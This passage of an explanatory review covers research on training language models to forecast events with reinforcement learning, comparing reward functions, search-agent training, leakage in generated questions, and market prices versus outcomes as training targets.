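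In the main comparison, the Brier-trained model ranked events better, and its advantage in AUC grew when each model's forecast was the median of five runs (0.771 compared with 0.752). That model probably used its evidence better. Recalibrating both sets of forecasts before fitting the BIN model again could show how much of the difference between the rewards is boldness.

The two models with the largest gains in information also wrote the longest answers. The Brier-trained model averaged 1,089 tokens (short pieces of text) and the Beta(8,8) model 2,692, while the other three averaged between 363 and 790. The longer reasoning might have produced the gains, or the rewards might have caused both separately.

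The experiment covers one model, one kind of question and one set of training settings, and three of the five rewards were tested with only one seed. The main BIN fit also pooled the five rollouts for each question, which may make its estimates seem more certain than they are. Three of the paper's five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, which has a commercial interest in such training and whose software generated the questions. Satopää, another author, helped develop the BIN model. Independent researchers could repeat the experiment with a different model and questions from another source.

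### Better evidence or better use of it

AlphaBet also learns to search, so its training can directly reduce missing information. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events, most with several forecast dates. The model's score on later events improved from 0.731 to 0.626, again on the scale from 0 to 2.

To find out why, the researchers saved the articles the model found before training and those it found after. They then gave each set to several "readers", which are models without search tools.

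| Reader | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |

Every reader did better with the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016. The two readers from other companies had no part in the training, so the new articles must have been more useful in general. But the trained reader beat the untrained one by about 0.06 with the same articles, so most of the measured improvement came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

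More than half of that advantage remained when the readers had no articles. Without articles, the untrained model scored worse than the 0.771 it would have got by splitting its probability evenly between the options. Training removed at least some harmful confidence, but the experiment does not separate bias from noise.

The readers' scores also do not explain the whole improvement from 0.731 to 0.626. The untrained model did better as a reader of its own articles (0.702) than as a search agent (0.731), possibly because the main test gave unusable answers the worst possible score, while the reader test replaced them with an even split.

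Training on several dates per event also helped. A version trained on one date per event scored 0.668. The advantage of using several dates was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed, but only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The same outcome can thus provide several useful training examples with different amounts of evidence, although they all share one chance result.

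*Do Your Own Research* also trained a model to search, with the Brier score as the reward. Calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and the model made 2.25 search attempts per rollout instead of 3.8. Without a test like the article swap, we can't tell whether the model wrote better queries or just gathered less information. The trained model scored 0.254, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, but if that is an ordinary Brier score, always answering 0.5 would have scored slightly better, at 0.25.

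*FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains on questions that are still open and rewards the model once they resolve, so the outcome cannot leak into the forecast. It reports better accuracy and Brier scores over consecutive days of training. Like the other total scores, these do not show which kind of error decreased.

### Open-ended questions

Chandak and colleagues trained on a different type of question, where the model has to name an answer, such as Ukraine's next prime minister, and give the probability that the answer is correct. They generated 52,183 of these questions from news articles and used them to train OpenForecaster8B, which is based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

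The reward for a correct answer with confidence *q* was based on 1 − (1 − *q*)², and the penalty for a wrong one was *q*². With this reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. On a hard question, a correct guess with a confidence of 0.05 receives only 0.0975, so the reward gave the model little incentive to look for plausible names. Adding 1 point for every correct answer cut the "Unknown" answers to about 4%. The bonus does not depend on the stated confidence, so for any given answer, the model still maximizes its expected reward by stating its actual probability of being correct.

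Rewarding correct answers alone had the opposite fault, making the model so overconfident that it scored worse than if it had reported zero confidence every time. The combined reward gave the best accuracy and matched the Brier reward on the probability score. It improved the search for possible answers, which is closer to using information than to correcting probabilities, but Chandak and colleagues did not estimate bias, information and noise.

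Leakage, where a question's text contains its answer, can ruin this kind of training. Over 40% of the selected questions originally had this problem, and training on the uncleaned questions made the model worse at forecasting. It may have learned to look for the answer in the question, but real forecasting questions do not contain the answer.

The trained model was also more consistent across related questions, but not in every respect. *OpenForecaster*, a post about the project, reports that on one measure, violations of a rule about combined events fell by 75%, while violations of the rule for an event and its opposite rose by 46%. The post gives an overall improvement of 15% on that measure, whereas the paper gives 44%, so the size of the benefit is unclear. A model that scores better after training may therefore still tend to agree with the question.

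The method may not transfer easily to search agents. When Ye and colleagues applied a version of it to GLM-4.5-Air, the score improved on one benchmark but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on another. After training on fixed articles, the model searched less. It also reported only one answer and its confidence, so the researchers had to divide the remaining probability evenly among the other options, which may have reduced its accuracy somewhat.

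### Outcomes or market prices as the target

All these methods learn from outcomes, which are 1 or 0 even when the right forecast was 0.6. For any one event, a prediction market's price is usually closer to the right forecast than the outcome is. But market prices may be wrong in the same way again and again, and a model trained only to imitate them is unlikely to beat them.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation to study this choice. In each run, a question opens with a market price, an intermediate event such as a test launch goes well or badly, the price updates, and the final outcome follows. The simulation repeats this *N* times and checks whether the average starting price, the average later price or the average outcome is closest to the true starting probability.

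The starting price was best when *N* was small, because it varied least, and the outcome was best when *N* was large, because its average has no bias. For values of *N* in between, the later price was sometimes best, especially when the market had misjudged the chance that the intermediate event would go well.

Suppose a test launch has a 0.6 probability of success, and the final launch succeeds with probability 0.8 after a successful test and 0.2 after a failed one. Before the test, the true probability that the final launch succeeds is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. If traders put the test's probability of success at 0.7 but get the other probabilities right, the market's starting price is 0.62.

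The starting price is wrong by 0.06 every time, so its squared error stays at 0.0036 however many similar events are averaged. The later price is either 0.8 or 0.2, and its average over *N* events has an expected squared error of 0.0864/*N*. The outcome's average has an expected squared error of 0.2464/*N*. The starting price is therefore the best target for up to 24 events, and the later price is the best beyond that. The outcome is better than the starting price after 68 events but never better than the later price, because the market makes no mistakes once the test is over. If the market also misjudged the final launch, the outcome would be the best target given enough events.

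Lee and colleagues conclude that market prices are more useful for training on rare kinds of event, and outcomes on common ones. Their simulation supports this in general, but they chose its settings as illustrations, so it does not show how common a kind of event must be before outcomes become more useful than real market prices. The simulation also repeats an event with the same probability each time, whereas a language model has to learn from events that are only loosely alike. If a market's errors differ from one kind of event to the next, those errors may partly cancel out.

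Training can also combine the market price and the outcome as targets. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Halawi and colleagues, that accepted forecasts between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price was 0.60 and the event happened, the method accepted any forecast from 0.60 to 0.75. This limits the influence of a surprising outcome, but it also keeps the model close to the market even when the market was badly wrong.

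Repeated training on the same outcomes may also push forecasts towards 0 and 1, a risk that Lee and colleagues also mention. A model that sees a question many times can learn its answer instead of a better way to forecast. This was unlikely in the scoring-rule experiment, since 200 steps with 32 questions each would cover only 6,400 of its 7,076 training questions. *Do Your Own Research* likewise went through its questions only once.

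Some researchers reward a model for the quality of its research as well as for the result. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes systems that grade an agent against written criteria, because scoring by outcome can reward a lucky guess and punish a well-supported forecast. These grades are available before the event resolves and do not depend on luck. But if the criteria favour the wrong habits, every graded rollout will reinforce them.
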